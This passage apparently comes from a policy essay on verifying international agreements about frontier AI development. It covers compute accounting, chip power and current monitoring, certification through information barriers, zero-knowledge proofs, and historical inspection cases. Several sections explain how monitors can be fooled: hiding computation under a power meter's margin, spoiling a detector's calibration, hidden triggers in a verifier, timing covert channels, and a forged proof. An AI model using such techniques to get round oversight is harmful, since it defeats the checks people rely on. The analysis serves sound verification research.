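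Parshall also assumes that inspectors can trust the grid data, that each visit to a guilty site succeeds, and that nobody generates power off the grid. These assumptions suit a government looking for private cheaters on its own territory. A state hiding its own program could falsify the data or build a generator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which is within the output range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

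#### Records of training runs

For each large training run, a developer can keep the code, the data and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. Inspectors pick random segments of the run, repeat them on computers they trust, and check that they get nearly the same result. If the developer had falsified 1% of the segments, checking 300 would catch at least one falsified segment about 95% of the time.

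Baker and colleagues consider this method promising but unfinished. A developer might fabricate records of computations it never performed, and inspectors still lack secure computing clusters that both sides trust. The method also covers only the runs a developer declares. To learn whether the chips did anything else, inspectors need some measure of the chips' total activity.

#### Monitoring the declared chips

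An electricity meter outside the chips seems a natural choice, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show why it is a weak check on its own. The energy cost of an operation depends on the data, the number format and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose the declared work could honestly use anything from 60 to 100 units of energy. The operator does it for 60, spends 40 on hidden work, and the meter shows 100, as it might for an honest operator. In general,

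hidden operations ≤ (most energy the declared work could explain − energy it really used) / energy per hidden operation.

Kimpson and colleagues measured Nvidia's A100 chips and found that, in the worst case, a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs faster. They constructed one schedule that would hide at least 41%. With the strictest additional checks, including a rerun of the declared work under the same conditions, the 116% limit fell to 5.9%.

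If the same percentage held for a data center with 100,000 H100s, it would still allow about 1.8 × 10^26 hidden operations a year, again enough to train a frontier model. The 5.9% is an upper limit, and a real cheater might manage less.

A finer sensor can help inspectors tell what kind of work a chip is doing. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip. A detector fitted only to readings from the declared work caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within that work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data center with 100,000 monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a stricter rule for raising alarms or a second check.

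The detector also depended on a clean recording of the declared work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the detector's alarm level, it completely stopped catching one form of disguised training. It also raised no alarms on honest work, so inspectors would not have known that it had failed. The experiment used a tiny AI model, and nobody knows yet how well the method would work across a whole data center.

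Other proposals would monitor the data instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would record a time-stamped digital fingerprint of all traffic in and out of a data center. The developer would later have to show that its declared work accounted for that traffic. The design is still only schematic. Security features inside the chips could reveal the most, but researchers have repeatedly broken such features in other products, and fixing flawed ones might mean replacing millions of chips. Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could get around monitoring either inside or outside the chips until there is substantial further research.

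Compute accounting also can't establish what a hidden program could do, however good the sensors are. It only bounds how much computation the program could have used. The rival still has to guess how efficient the developer's secret algorithms are, and DeepSeek's R1 showed how wrong such guesses can be.

### How much a failed search proves

Failing to find a near-threshold system is evidence that none exists, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed.

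Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a hidden program. In 1,000 such cases, it expects 100 hidden programs. An inspection that finds 80% of them leaves 20 among the 920 cases where it found nothing, so the government's suspicion falls to about 2%. An inspection that finds only 30% leaves 70 among 970, and suspicion falls only to about 7%. The result also depends heavily on how likely the government thought a hidden program was before the inspection.

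| Suspicion before the search | After a search that finds 30% | After a search that finds 80% | After a search that finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% | 5% |
| 90% | 86% | 64% | 31% |

A government that attacks when its suspicion exceeds 20% would hold off if its suspicion started at 50% and a search with an 80% chance of finding a near-threshold system found none. If its suspicion started at 90%, it would attack even if a search with a 95% chance of finding one found none.

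Repeating a weak search helps if each attempt has an independent chance of success. If five independent searches that would each detect 30% of hidden programs all found nothing, a 10% suspicion that a hidden program exists would fall to about 2%. But a satellite that misses an underground site once will probably miss it again for the same reason. Suppose half of all hidden programs are invisible to satellites and each pass detects 60% of the others. The first pass then detects 30% of all hidden programs, and if it finds nothing, suspicion falls from 10% to about 7%. Further passes can detect only programs in the visible half, so suspicion never falls below about 5%.

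The government would do better to add a method that fails for different reasons than satellites and grid monitoring do. An underground site with its own generator might escape both, but people would still have to build and maintain it. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programs and interviews with staff, which need no new technology and can provide evidence on all three claims. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret project of that size would involve many people who could reveal it.

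Baker and colleagues warn that a state could confine the secret to a small, carefully vetted group, and that automation may reduce the number of people a project needs. This is a problem for anyone who fears intelligence recursion, because a program near that threshold might need very few researchers, though it would still need electricians and technicians.

A search can also deter cheating. By a standard rule that Parshall uses, evasion pays when

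probability of detection < gain / (gain + penalty).

If the gain from a hidden program is nine times the penalty, the chance of detection must be at least 90% to deter cheating. A state that expects superintelligence to bring it dominance may see the gain as even larger. Its rival knows this and will be more suspicious from the start.

### Iraq and South Africa

In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed chemical and biological weapons that it had not declared to UN inspectors, without keeping proper records. It then denied until 1995 that it had ever had an offensive biological weapons program. When Iraq told the United Nations in December 2002 that it had no weapons of mass destruction, the claim was true, but few governments had reason to take its word.

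UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out hundreds of inspections. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the nuclear inspectors, reported that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons program. Hans Blix, who headed the chemical and biological inspections, had more trouble resolving the open questions. Iraq said, for instance, that it had destroyed about 8,500 liters of anthrax in 1991, but it had no convincing evidence. It offered to help inspectors test the soil where it had dumped the material, but soil samples could not show how much had gone into the ground twelve years earlier. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq that March.

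The table suggests why the inspections did not change more minds in Washington. Vice President Dick Cheney had said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" that Iraq had such weapons. Someone who has no doubt will assume after a failed search that the weapons are well hidden, and Iraq's grudging cooperation encouraged that assumption. Some American officials also wanted to remove Saddam Hussein whatever the inspectors found, so no evidence about weapons could have changed their minds.

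South Africa had to prove something similar after building and dismantling six nuclear bombs. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared its stock of nuclear material, but it did not admit until March 1993 that it had built the bombs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had to establish that it had not kept some of the highly enriched uranium.

They could do so largely because South Africa had kept the operating records of its enrichment plant. The inspectors worked out how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced and compared that with what the government had declared. At first the figures for uranium-235 did not seem to balance. The government gave the inspectors more records and let them interview former staff and visit any site they reasonably asked to see. The inspectors eventually concluded that the declared amount was consistent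 with what the plant could have made.

South Africa also had a more receptive audience than Iraq did. It had given up its weapons voluntarily, its leaders wanted to end the country's isolation, and nobody was preparing to invade while the inspectors worked. Equally good records might have done less to help a government whose rivals had already decided not to believe it.

An AI developer can't control its rival's prior belief, but it can keep records. It would need to record every chip it buys and every large training run, starting well before anyone accuses it of hiding something. If it also deposited time-stamped fingerprints of those records with an outside party, it could later show that it had not rewritten them, without revealing their contents in the meantime. A developer that waits for an accusation may end up in Iraq's position: it may truthfully say that it scrapped chips years ago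 but have no evidence.

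## How disclosures can guide a saboteur

A developer that keeps good records and shows them to a rival may also help the rival plan an attack. The records might reveal where the project is weak, such as a site it could not easily replace, or when an interruption would set it back furthest. Knowing either makes an attack more likely to succeed. A rival that knows exactly what to disrupt can also do so with fewer resources and less risk of harming bystanders and provoking retaliation.

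Disclosure can also help a rival catch up. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that an inspector who only wanted to check the size of a training run could learn how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable industrial process. Catching up might calm the rival, since a government that is close behind has less reason to fear domination. But the developer would lose some of its lead, and a second program might approach the threshold sooner.

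### When a reassuring disclosure invites an attack

In the earlier example, a government saw reassuring evidence about a rival's program and lowered p, its estimate of the chance of a crossing, from 0.25 to about 0.07. Its cutoff for attacking, C/(sL), was 0.20, so it held off. In that example, the evidence affected only p. Suppose it also contains enough detail to raise the attack's chance of success (s) from 0.5 to 0.9 and cut its cost (C) from 10 to 5. With L still at 100, the cutoff falls to 5/(0.9 × 100), or about 0.06. The government now expects to lose 6.9 if it holds off and 5.7 if it attacks, so it attacks even though it considers the program 93% likely to be far from the threshold.

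| What the government learns | p | s | C | Cutoff | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Reassuring evidence only | 0.07 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.20 | No |
| Evidence, and how to attack more effectively | 0.07 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.11 | No |
| Evidence, and how to attack more cheaply | 0.07 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.10 | No |
| Evidence, and how to do both | 0.07 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.06 | Yes |

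The detailed disclosure divides both p and the cutoff by about 3.6, so the government is roughly as inclined to attack as before. Disclosure reassures only when it lowers suspicion faster than it makes an attack easier and more effective. Mueller likewise notes in the Perry World House collection that openness about technology may make a rival less hostile but better able to attack.

Across 1,000 such programs, the evidence without the detail reduced mistaken attacks from 750 to 75. With the detail, the number returns to 750, and 675 of those attacks are better aimed than before. The attacker's expected loss falls slightly, from 17.75 to 16.9 per program, so it has a reason to ask for the detail even though it doesn't need it to judge a program's distance from the threshold. Asking would be shortsighted, because a developer that expected to be attacked either way would disclose nothing, and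 the attacker's expected loss would go back up to 22.5. A rival that wants reliable evidence therefore does better if it accepts less detail.

A disclosure can even endanger a program that was safe. Suppose the government starts at p = 0.15, below its original cutoff, so it would leave a silent developer alone. The developer then truthfully releases weaker evidence, which 90% of far programs and 40% of near ones could produce. This lowers p to about 0.07, but if the detail in the disclosure also lowers the cutoff to 0.06, the government attacks despite being less suspicious than before.

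Information about timing also matters because a real government can choose when to attack. If it learns that a project will be most exposed in six months, it may wait, which leaves time for talks. If it learns that the project will be much harder to stop after six months, it has a reason to attack before then.

### Which disclosures help an attacker most

The danger of a disclosure depends on the kind of information it contains. The ratings below are rough judgments, and they assume the rival can check what the developer tells it.

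| Disclosure | Reassurance | Targeting value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | High | Low | It limits what a program could have built but gives no place or date |
| Capability results | Moderate | Low | They show what declared models can do, but a low score does not prove weakness |
| Site locations | Low alone, higher with inspections | Low for famous sites, high for obscure ones | Inspectors need to know where to look, and so does an attacker |
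| Training schedules | Moderate | High | They help a rival notice undeclared work and show when an interruption would hurt most |
| Staff | Low to moderate | High | Interviews can expose a hidden project, but names put people at risk |
| Security arrangements | Very low | Very high | They reveal almost nothing about distance from the threshold |

A developer can usually publish its total computing power at little risk. Capability results are also fairly safe to publish if the developer leaves out the methods behind them, which would help a rival catch up. The developer can keep its security arrangements secret without making its program look any closer to the threshold.

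However, a rival has little reason to believe a total it cannot check. To verify it, inspectors may have to visit sites, examine records of training runs and talk to staff, so the safest disclosure depends on riskier ones. States have sometimes accepted such risks in return for a promise. India and Pakistan, for example, exchange lists of nuclear sites that each has agreed not to attack. Technical methods that let inspectors check a claim without seeing the underlying detail may also reduce the risk.

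A rival can also learn more by combining disclosures than from any one of them. In Daley's example, a laboratory regularly confirms that its computing stays below a limit. Each confirmation looks harmless, but a series of them may reveal when the laboratory runs its experiments. Outages may show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival that compares such data with hiring, publications and power use may be able to work out the development schedule the developer withheld. It can also store the data and analyze them again with better AI, so the developer has to consider what future systems might infer as well as what analysts can see today.

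### What satellites and commercial records already reveal

A disclosure helps an attacker only if it adds to what the attacker already knows. The location of a large data center usually adds little, since satellites can spot the building, researchers can trace most frontier chips to their owners, and companies announce many of their biggest sites. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that rivals could easily observe even a secretive government project in the American desert.

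Outsiders know much less about what happens inside the data centers. A satellite image does not show whether a building is used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and a sales record shows who bought the chips but not what they are for. Suppose a rival knows of ten large data centers and believes that one of them hosts most of a developer's frontier research. A random pick would have a 10% chance of being right. A disclosure that identified the research site would raise that to 100%, even though all ten addresses were already public.

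The same disclosure would protect the other nine, which is partly why Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections. They also hope that better information would confine a conflict to AI programs and spare populations. A well-informed attacker would probably do less incidental damage, but the prospect of such damage is also a reason not to attack. A government that would have to disrupt ten data centers, along with the hospitals and banks that depend on them, has a much stronger reason to hold back than one that needs to disrupt only the research site. Precise information could therefore make attacks more frequent, even if each one did less harm.

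Better observation from outside does not remove this problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) finds that small satellites and AI do not always make arms control agreements easier. They can replace some inspections, but they may also make espionage more effective. A photograph that reveals little today may become useful once an inspector reports what the building in it is for.

### The tradeoff between transparency and security

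*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models this problem formally. One state might secretly arm, and another wants to be sure it is not. The first state decides whether to allow monitoring, which makes cheating easier to detect but may also reveal information that would help the monitoring state in a war or an arms race.

An agreement therefore has to satisfy two requirements. Monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating does not pay. It must also reveal so little of military value that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. If t is the probability of detecting a violation, the first requirement sets a minimum for t and the second sets a maximum. An agreement is possible only when

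minimum t that deters cheating ≤ maximum t that is safe to allow.

For example, if inspectors need a 70% chance of catching a violation, but any access that gives them more than a 60% chance would expose too much, no level of monitoring works. Both governments might prefer an agreement to an arms race and still fail to reach one.

In the model, if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, there would be no maximum, and an agreement would always be possible, even over a decisive weapon. This adds to Debs and Monteiro's argument that hidden arming can lead to preventive war. A state could end its rival's uncertainty by allowing inspections, so the uncertainty persists only if inspections are dangerous.

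This result is too hopeful for AI today, because it assumes that a cooperative state could make monitoring perfect if it had to. Inspectors cannot yet reliably rule out hidden computation even at declared data centers. The model also assumes that monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never leads to a false accusation. A developer that opened its AI program to real inspectors would risk both espionage and being falsely accused.

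Coe and Vaynman test their theory on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", because France might stop trusting British promises of protection. A developer far from the AI threshold could have a similar worry, since the evidence that reassures its rival may also reveal the developer's weakness.

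The tradeoff is sometimes less severe. In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities at any time and place, then realized it could not accept such inspections itself. The two countries later agreed to narrower inspections that revealed less, and they still eliminated a whole class of missiles.

Daley adds that politics can make the tradeoff worse. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number was based on seismology, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Daley expects a similar cycle with AI. Fear of espionage leads a state to restrict access, which leaves some doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of espionage.

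### The "dead zone" and the proposed AI cartel

Coe and Vaynman argue that the tradeoff is especially severe when a restricted activity looks like an ordinary one and takes place near unrelated secrets. Much AI work fits this description, since the same data center may serve commercial customers, military programs and intelligence agencies.

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines how a military technology's civilian uses affect the chances of cooperation over it. In the Perry World House collection, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look so similar that inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and how a state uses its systems. AI also has so many uses across the economy and armed forces that this access would expose secrets far beyond the agreement's subject. Nuclear inspections were easier to accept because a visit to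 a power plant reveals little about a country's conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a bad idea.

This argument is stronger for AI in weapons than for research near the AGI threshold. A drone's navigation software may be nearly the same whether it delivers parcels or bombs. But a frontier training run needs thousands of advanced chips, which inspectors can count without reading anyone's code. Daley places large-scale computing somewhere between missile silos, which are fairly easy to observe, and biotechnology, in which the same equipment can make beer or a biological weapon. That seems more accurate than describing it as a dead zone, at least while the most dangerous research still needs large data centers. Inspectors trying to learn what the chips were doing would soon face the problem that Vaynman and Volpe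 describe.

As an alternative, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", a group of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognize. Members might give military systems verifiable watermarks, run them on distinctive hardware and require that people be able to follow their decisions. They would share military AI only with states that adopted the same standards. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. Vaynman and Volpe compare them to American chemical companies, which stood to lose up to $600 million a year if they were left outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

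The cartel would do little to prevent a false alarm about AGI. An intelligence recursion could take place entirely in a civilian laboratory, and a watermark on a weapon would not show how close that laboratory is to AGI. The cartel's audits would also require access to military AI systems and the places where developers build them, which brings back the risk of espionage. Distinctive military hardware would be easier for both inspectors and attackers to identify.

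Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel could work only if the first state to reach AGI would not gain a massive advantage that let it eliminate its adversaries, hiding military AI would not bring a large or lasting benefit, and the rules would not expose sensitive corporate information. A government that accepts the case for MAIM does not believe the first condition holds. The cartel is therefore most likely to work between governments that have little reason to sabotage each other.

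### Espionage and the UN inspections in Iraq

Iraq is the clearest case in which inspections and espionage overlapped. In the 1990s, UN inspectors searched for weapons of mass destruction there while the United States secretly helped Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, state as fact that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams. They say only that American agents "reportedly" used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

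Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to enter them. But he also lived in them, and a visit could reveal how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing Iraq's weapons programs and protecting Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without also learning about his security.

Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at sites connected with Saddam's security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq might also be protecting the regime. The inspections therefore produced misleading evidence as well as a security risk, because Iraq could have refused access to a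 site whether or not it held weapons. A refusal should have raised p in the decision rule much less than it did.

Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that without the tradeoff, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. This is harder to believe, given Iraq's earlier concealment of real weapons work and Washington's interest in removing Saddam. Fear of espionage explains part of Iraq's behavior, but not the whole conflict.

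### Iran's accusations and the June 2025 strikes

Iran has accused the IAEA of helping its enemies choose targets, but the public evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence about Iraq. On June 10, 2025, three days before Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, the Iranian news agency Fars published claims from an unnamed intelligence source. According to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*, the source claimed that the IAEA had secretly given Israeli intelligence Iran's confidential letters and the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. *Iran Slams IAEA For Role In Nuke Scientists' Deaths* (Singh, 2025) reports that after the war, Iran's consul general in India blamed leaks by IAEA staff for the deaths of 16 more scientists and researchers.

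Iran said captured Israeli documents proved its case. The Israeli outlet Ynet reported in *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* that the first documents Iran published were mainly the personal correspondence of Israel's envoy to the IAEA and did not appear to deal directly with the agency's head, Rafael Grossi. The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site* reported that Grossi said the information Iran claimed to have seized on Israel's nuclear program seemed to refer to the Soreq research center. This suggests Iran had obtained some genuine Israeli material, but it is not evidence that the IAEA leaked anything.

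The sequence of events in June is much better documented. On June 12, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day instead, as Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts. The targets included a tunnel network at Isfahan where diplomats believe the plant is, but the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location in November 2026. The timing does not show that the declaration guided the attack, because a campaign of that size would have taken far longer than a day to prepare and foreign governments already knew about Iran's older enrichment plants. But the strikes prevented an inspection that might have answered some questions about the new plant.

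Iran's parliament soon voted 221 to 0, with one abstention, to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and Grossi announced on July 4 that his inspectors had left, Iran International reported. Some inspections later resumed, but none at the bombed sites. In the quarter before the IAEA board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

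In a statement to that meeting, Iran made a more plausible complaint than its accusation of collusion. The United States sits on the IAEA's board, so it would learn what inspectors found, and Iran said it had no solid guarantee that nobody would use the information for further attacks. Iran also pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program. AFP's *US announces $20 million reward for intel on Iran's nuclear programme* (2026) describes the reward as covering facilities, equipment and personnel. Iran's complaint would hold even if every inspector were honest. An AI developer would have the same reason to distrust an inspectorate that had to report its findings to the developer's main rival.

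The governments that fear an Iranian bomb know less about the program than they did before the strikes. Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained in November that the IAEA had been unable to keep track of it for a year and a half.

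## Certification that withholds targetable detail

A developer that distrusts its rival's inspectors could let someone else examine its sensitive records and report only a conclusion to the rival. For example, the rival might receive a monthly certificate that the program is more than a year from an agreed threshold, without learning where or when the developer trains its models. In the decision rule, such a certificate should lower p without making an attack cheaper or more likely to succeed. But the rival has to trust a conclusion it cannot check directly, and even the conclusion alone may help an attacker.

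### The steps of a certification

The two governments first agree on a question for inspectors to answer. They could settle beforehand on a threshold, the effective compute likely needed to reach it, and how fast effective compute grows, so that inspectors only have to measure the program and apply the formula. Asking whether the program is more than a year from AGI would instead leave inspectors to make their own forecast. Baker and colleagues caution that inspectors can verify a technical rule perfectly and still not address the policy concern behind it. The rival therefore has to trust that a program that passes is safe to leave alone. A developer could exploit this gap by bargaining for a test that misses its most advanced work. The rival could propose questions whose answers would help it attack, such as whether a particular data center hosts the largest training run.

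Next, the developer commits to its records. It puts each one through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, and hands over the fingerprints. If it later changes a single character of a record, the fingerprint no longer matches. Inspectors choose which records to examine only after they have the fingerprints, so the developer can't alter just the ones they ask for.

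The developer could still falsify the records before committing to them, so inspectors have to compare them with physical evidence such as chips and power use. The rival could also try to recover a record from its fingerprint. If a record contains only the number of chips at a site, and that number is below a million, a computer can hash every possible number and find the match within seconds. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

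The inspectors then run their tests inside the developer's facility, so its models and records never leave. Each side has to trust the equipment. The developer might rig a machine that it stores between visits, and the inspectors might bring one that secretly records the developer's data. The two sides can reduce both risks by building ten identical machines together. The inspectors pick one at random to use and take the other nine home to examine. A single rigged machine would escape examination only 10% of the time. The machine used in the tests stays at the facility, so the inspectors cannot extract secrets from it later.

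The results pass through an information barrier, a device or procedure that lets inspectors learn a verdict without seeing the data behind it. In the simplest version, a sealed computer analyzes the data and lights a green or red lamp. The developer must trust that the lamp reveals nothing else, and the rival must trust that green means the program passed. A dishonest developer might hide a trigger in the software that turns the lamp green whenever its staff load the data in a certain order.

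A dishonest rival might encode information in how long the computer waits before lighting the lamp, from one to eight whole seconds. Eight possible waits carry three bits, so 17 tests would carry 51 bits, enough to specify any point on Earth to within a few meters. A fixed wait would close that channel, but engineers would also have to identify every other one.

Finally, the certifier issues the verdict. The developer has to trust the certifier's staff not to pass on anything more in private, and the rival has to trust that nobody has deceived, bribed or threatened them. The rival could also publicly reject a verdict it privately believes, if it wants an excuse to attack.

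### How warhead inspectors compare secret objects

Nuclear physicists have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. A country that agrees to dismantle warheads has to convince inspectors that the warheads are real without revealing their design. The test has to be complete, meaning genuine warheads nearly always pass, and sound, meaning fakes nearly always fail even if the country tries to cheat. In an AI certification, an incomplete test would cause false alarms and an unsound one would miss breakthroughs.

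*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) describes two approaches, including the attribute approach, in which the two sides agree on a few properties that a warhead should have. Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA developed a system that checked for plutonium, a minimum mass of it and limits on its mix of isotopes. The system needed no secret object for comparison, but a host that knows the limits also knows exactly which fakes would pass.

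The template approach compares each warhead with one that inspectors already believe is genuine, perhaps because they chose it from a missile on active duty. This is harder to fool, but the measurements would reveal the design. An information barrier could hide the measurements. Glaser and colleagues think barriers make the equipment so complex that both sides would struggle to check it, so they wanted a test that never measures secret information.

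Their method is a zero-knowledge protocol, a procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their example, Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, and both buckets in each pair contain the same large, random number of marbles. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.

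Suppose each bag holds 37 marbles and each of the last two buckets already held 5,412. Bob counts 5,449 in both, so he knows that the bags were equal. He doesn't know how many marbles were in the buckets before, so he learns almost nothing about how many each bag held. If one bag held only 30, Alice would need a pair of buckets that differed by seven to hide it. She could prepare one such pair, but the trick would work only if Bob left that pair unchecked, which he would do one time in ten. If they repeated the procedure, her chance of succeeding both times would be one in a hundred.

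The warhead version uses neutrons instead of marbles. The three developed it further in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A beam passes through the warhead into an array of detectors, and dense parts let fewer neutrons through. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead would bring the total to a fixed number. The example below uses three detectors and a fixed number of 1,000.

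| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count loaded in advance | 300 | 600 | 350 |
| Neutrons through a genuine warhead | 700 | 400 | 650 |
| Total the inspectors see | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Neutrons through one with plutonium missing | 700 | 550 | 650 |
| Total the inspectors see | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,000 |

With a genuine warhead, the inspectors see a count of 1,000 everywhere, as they would with nothing in the beam, so they learn nothing about its shape. Real counts would vary randomly by about 32, the square root of 1,000, so the extra 150 from the altered warhead would stand out.

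The host could hide the missing plutonium by loading 450 into the middle detector instead of 600. To prevent this, the protocol requires the host to supply two loaded arrays, and the inspectors decide at random which one to use on the reference warhead and which on the warhead they are testing. A host that loaded one array correctly and falsified the other has a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round. After five rounds its chance is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Glaser (2015) describes this as 95% confidence.

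In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tried the method on steel and aluminum cubes. Their detectors were tubes in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, because electronic detectors would be easier to tamper with. An arrangement identical to the reference produced a flat pattern of about 1,200 bubbles per detector. Three altered arrangements stood out clearly. A fourth, in which one aluminum cube replaced a steel one, gave a weaker signal that chance alone would produce about 1.3% of the time, so inspectors might want to repeat the test.

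Philippe and colleagues also calculated how often a host could cheat successfully if inspectors tested nine fakes against one genuine reference and each test missed 10% of mismatches. The host's best plan is to match nine arrays to the fakes and one to the reference. The inspectors have a 10% chance of assigning every array to the object it matches. In the other 90% of cases, the test misses the mismatch 10% of the time, so the host has a 19% chance of escaping detection. A second round would cut that to about 4%. A failed test reveals something about the difference between the two objects, so secrecy holds only if the host is honest, which may deter some cheating.

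Nobody has yet turned these ideas into a routine inspection. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* says that decades of research have not produced a fully worked-out optimal protocol.

### What carries over to AI

AI inspectors could borrow several of these techniques, such as choosing at random after the host has committed and taking spare equipment home. Digital objects are even easier to compare. Two copies of a model have the same fingerprint, without any random noise, so an inspector can confirm that the model in the test room is the one customers use.

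The template approach doesn't work for AI, however, because there is no reference object for "far from AGI". Warheads of the same type are almost identical, but harmless AI programs may have little in common. An earlier certified version of the same program wouldn't work as the reference either, because an honest developer's next model is supposed to differ from its last. Certifiers would have to check attributes instead, such as whether computing power or test scores stay under a limit, and a developer that knew the limits could stay just below them while advancing in some other way.

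The attribute approach is also weaker for AI than for warheads. Hiding plutonium makes a warhead fail an inspection that requires a minimum mass, whereas hiding chips helps a developer pass one that sets a maximum on computing power. The reassurance from even a perfect certificate for the declared program therefore depends on how well inspectors can search for hidden ones.

### AI methods and their readiness

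Developers could equip their chips with a built-in secret key that signs a record of the code each chip has run, and anyone with the matching public key could check the signature. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes adding devices for this purpose to the data centers, including government and military ones, that train the most powerful models. A data center could be completely cut off from outside networks, and only short, verifiable statements of compliance would leave it. But those statements would cover only data centers that had the devices.

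Baker and colleagues think features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. The main obstacle is that China would have to trust an American chip designer not to have given Washington a copy of the keys or a hidden way in. Baker and colleagues recommend open designs that many experts have examined, but someone would then have to scan finished chips to confirm that they match the design, which is still a research problem.

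Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need to trust hardware. The most interesting recent test came from Google, though it concerned quantum computing rather than AI. Google researchers found that a future quantum computer could break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies among other things, with fewer resources than previously thought. They wanted to warn people without publishing instructions, so they consulted the US government and then released a zero-knowledge proof, as Google Research explains in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*.

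*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how its authors proved that they had a circuit, a list of operations for a quantum computer, that was below a stated size and performed a crucial step of the attack correctly on most inputs. Their software ran the secret circuit on about 9,000 random inputs and produced a proof that it had passed. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the circuit.

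Within weeks, the security firm Trail of Bits had forged a better proof than Google's. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a fake circuit that seemed to need none of the most demanding quantum operations but actually used almost six million. Google's checking program did not confirm that each instruction was valid, so malformed instructions could run without being counted. It also allowed operations that no quantum computer can perform. Google's original verifier accepted the forgery, which looked just like a real proof. Google has since fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still stand.

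The underlying mathematics was sound, and the forgery exploited ordinary programming errors. An AI developer could exploit similar errors, so before relying on the checking software, both governments would want their best hackers to attack it. They could do this openly, because the software contains no secrets.

Scale is a bigger obstacle. Google's program simulated about 17 million operations on each of 9,024 inputs, or roughly 1.5 × 10^11 in total. A training run of 10^26 operations is more than 600 trillion times larger. The two kinds of operation are not equivalent, but the gap matters because the proof has to cover every step. Trail of Bits notes that such proofs therefore take a lot of computation to generate, although engineers have made them possible for complex programs. A developer could much more easily prove a simpler claim about its records, such as that the chip-hours it has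 committed to add up to less than an agreed limit.

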